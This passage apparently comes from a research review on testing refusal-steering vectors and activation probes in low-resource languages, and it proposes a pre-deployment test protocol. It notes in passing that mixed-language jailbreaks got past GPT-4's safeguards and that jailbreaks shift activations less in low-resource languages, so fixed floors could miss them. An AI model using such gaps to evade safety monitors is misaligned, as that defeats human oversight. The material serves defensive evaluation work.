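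Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination also shifted one model's political answers up to 25% to the right and another's up to 28% to the left. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target usually reduced side effects. For bias, however, steering triggered too often because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used for calibration. A change of language could make such a trigger misfire in the same way.

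### Fluency and the language of the answer

A model that refuses a Thai request in fluent English may pass a safety test, but its answer may still be of little use to the user. A prompt can cause this switch to English even without steering. Qwen often answered in English when the jailbreak was in English, whatever the language of the request, so Yoo and colleagues translated their jailbreak.

Features learned from English text may also give poorer control over the output than features learned from several languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on English with ones trained on several languages, using translation and cross-lingual summarisation. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with the multilingual autoencoders produced the intended language more often and gave better text. The gains on Llama 3.1 8B were smaller. These experiments steered the output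 language, so they don't show how often a refusal vector changes it. An automatic language check on every answer could easily measure that.

### Translation errors

Most of the multilingual evidence rests on machine-translated prompts, and the usual check on them, back-translation, is weak. When Wang and colleagues ran this check, Yoruba scored 10 points lower than Thai. Aziz and colleagues scored the same translations with a different tool and got 90 for Thai and 92 for Yoruba. A score of 90 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the scoring tool behaves.

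Reading the prompts reveals problems that such scores miss. Ivanova gives the example of a request to promote body shaming whose Belarusian version reads roughly as a call to promote "shaming for one's body shaming (or shame)". A model that gives a harmless answer to this prompt may not have understood it.

Error ranges don't cover such faults. For compliance in Bashkir after the English vector is removed, Ivanova gives a 95% range of 96.5% to 98.8%. That 2.3-point range corresponds to a normalised effect anywhere from 0.71 to 0.90, even if the starting rate is exact. The range comes from resampling the same prompts, so it would be just as narrow if many of them were badly translated.

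Translated benchmarks also lack dangers that were missing from the English originals. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that translated benchmarks underrepresent harms rooted in local culture. In one of the studies, a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe. Test sets with prompts written by native speakers exist for several Asian languages, but African languages have fewer safety benchmarks of any kind.

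### Errors in judging the answers

Aziz and colleagues provide the best check on a judge model in low-resource languages. Their annotators reviewed 600 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and agreed with 92.5% of them, ranging from 88% to 97% across six languages. But they disagreed with 32 of the 146 refusal verdicts (22%). The judge also missed some refusals, so it overstated the refusal rate by about 3 percentage points overall. The annotators read English translations, so the audit can't show how a native speaker would judge the original answers.

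A judge can also mislabel garbled text as compliance or refusal. Comparing results before and after steering won't cancel these errors if steering itself garbles the text. Li, Fastowski and colleagues gave their judge a third label for incomprehensible answers.

### Calibrate the English vector or replace it?

A native vector may help when an English one works poorly, but only if the model already shows the behaviour in that language. Computing one also takes more data. When Aziz and colleagues tested how well vectors identify harmful prompts, a vector computed from a few target-language examples usually did worse than their pooled vector with a threshold set on the same examples. One or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve the threshold.

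Pooled vectors are a sensible default for refusal, since they matched or beat English ones on all three models. With a pooled vector, a developer also doesn't have to decide which native vector to use when someone mixes Hindi and English. The native Assistant Axes did slightly better than the English one, so native vectors are still worth testing if the developer has plenty of reliable data.

Calibration examples from one language can sometimes work for others. Aziz and colleagues calibrated classifiers with examples from one low-resource language and tested them on others. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, with 1 being a perfect score.

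| Model | Tested on the same language | Tested on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Borrowing Swahili examples for Sinhala might therefore be fine on Gemma but would be risky on Llama.

There is a strong case for calibrating in each language because it takes so little work. Native speakers could write 64 examples in an afternoon, which would also avoid translation errors. However, the evidence comes only from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Better thresholds also don't help when a model still answers after the vector has been added.

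Capping is harder to calibrate. Taking the 25th percentile again in Swahili may not give an equivalent floor, because Qwen often fails to stay in character in low-resource languages, so the mix of responses would differ. A floor set at a fixed distance below each language's default state would work less well in low-resource languages, because successful jailbreaks moved Qwen's activations less there (5.7% of their length) than in high-resource languages (8.0%). For example, a floor 7% below the default would catch the average jailbreak in high-resource languages but miss it in low-resource ones. These averages are uncertain, but they suggest that calibrating the floor for each language requires jailbreak examples as well as ordinary conversations.

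The unsteered model's refusal rate on harmful requests is worth knowing, but it can't replace a steering test. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* predicts that steering will fail if this rate is below 15% or above 60%. In Ivanova's results, however, adding the English vector raised refusals substantially in both Tajik, which started below 15%, and Belarusian, which started above 60%.

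### A test before deployment

A reasonable test for a refusal vector would have these parts:

1. **Languages.** Include at least two languages at each resource level, with different scripts. Pairs such as Hindi and Urdu, which are close in speech but written differently, help to separate script from other causes. Add mixed-language prompts, since Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which these got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 40% of the time.
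2. **Prompts.** Match each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. Use the same translated set in every language for comparison, and a second set by native speakers for local harms. Keep the examples used for calibration out of the final test.
3. **Vectors.** Compare no steering with the English, pooled and native vectors, and with several random vectors of the same length.
4. **Strengths.** Try at least four, set as fractions of the average activation length in each language. Compare the vectors at strengths that cause the same rate of false refusals, because a vector can always gain refusals by causing more false ones.
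5. **Answers.** Score harmfulness, refusal, relevance, fluency and output language separately. Native speakers should grade a sample of the original answers in each language without knowing which ones were steered.
6. **Other behaviour.** Repeat the tests with jailbreaks, and check ordinary tasks and traits that the vector wasn't meant to change.

A developer who uses the vector as a monitor should keep the English threshold fixed, measure misses and false alarms in each language, and then measure them again after calibration. Anyone drawing conclusions about a model in general should also test what happens when the vector is removed, because adding it can't show that the model normally relies on it.

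The set of harmless prompts has to be fairly large. If a model refuses none of 50 harmless prompts, its true rate of false refusals could still be as high as about 6%. With 500 prompts, that limit falls to about 0.6%. The developer should also set the acceptable rates before testing and apply them to each language separately, because an average over 20 languages could look excellent even if the safeguard fails completely in one.

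### What developers have published

No developer's system card or outside audit appears to report steering or probe tests of a safety behaviour, such as refusal, in languages other than English. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

In the nearest published example, the interpretability company Goodfire worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten on probes that detect personal information in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Probes built on sparse autoencoders generalised from synthetic to real messages much better than other probes did. This shows that a company can test activation monitors on multilingual traffic, but harmful intent may vary more between languages than personal information such as a phone number, which looks much the same in any language.

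Google's work on detecting cyber misuse is more directly related to safety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that it is still hard to make probes robust to inputs that differ from the training data. Text in a new language is one such input. Outsiders can run the test described above on models with public weights, but only the developers of Gemini, Claude and other closed models have access to those models' activations.
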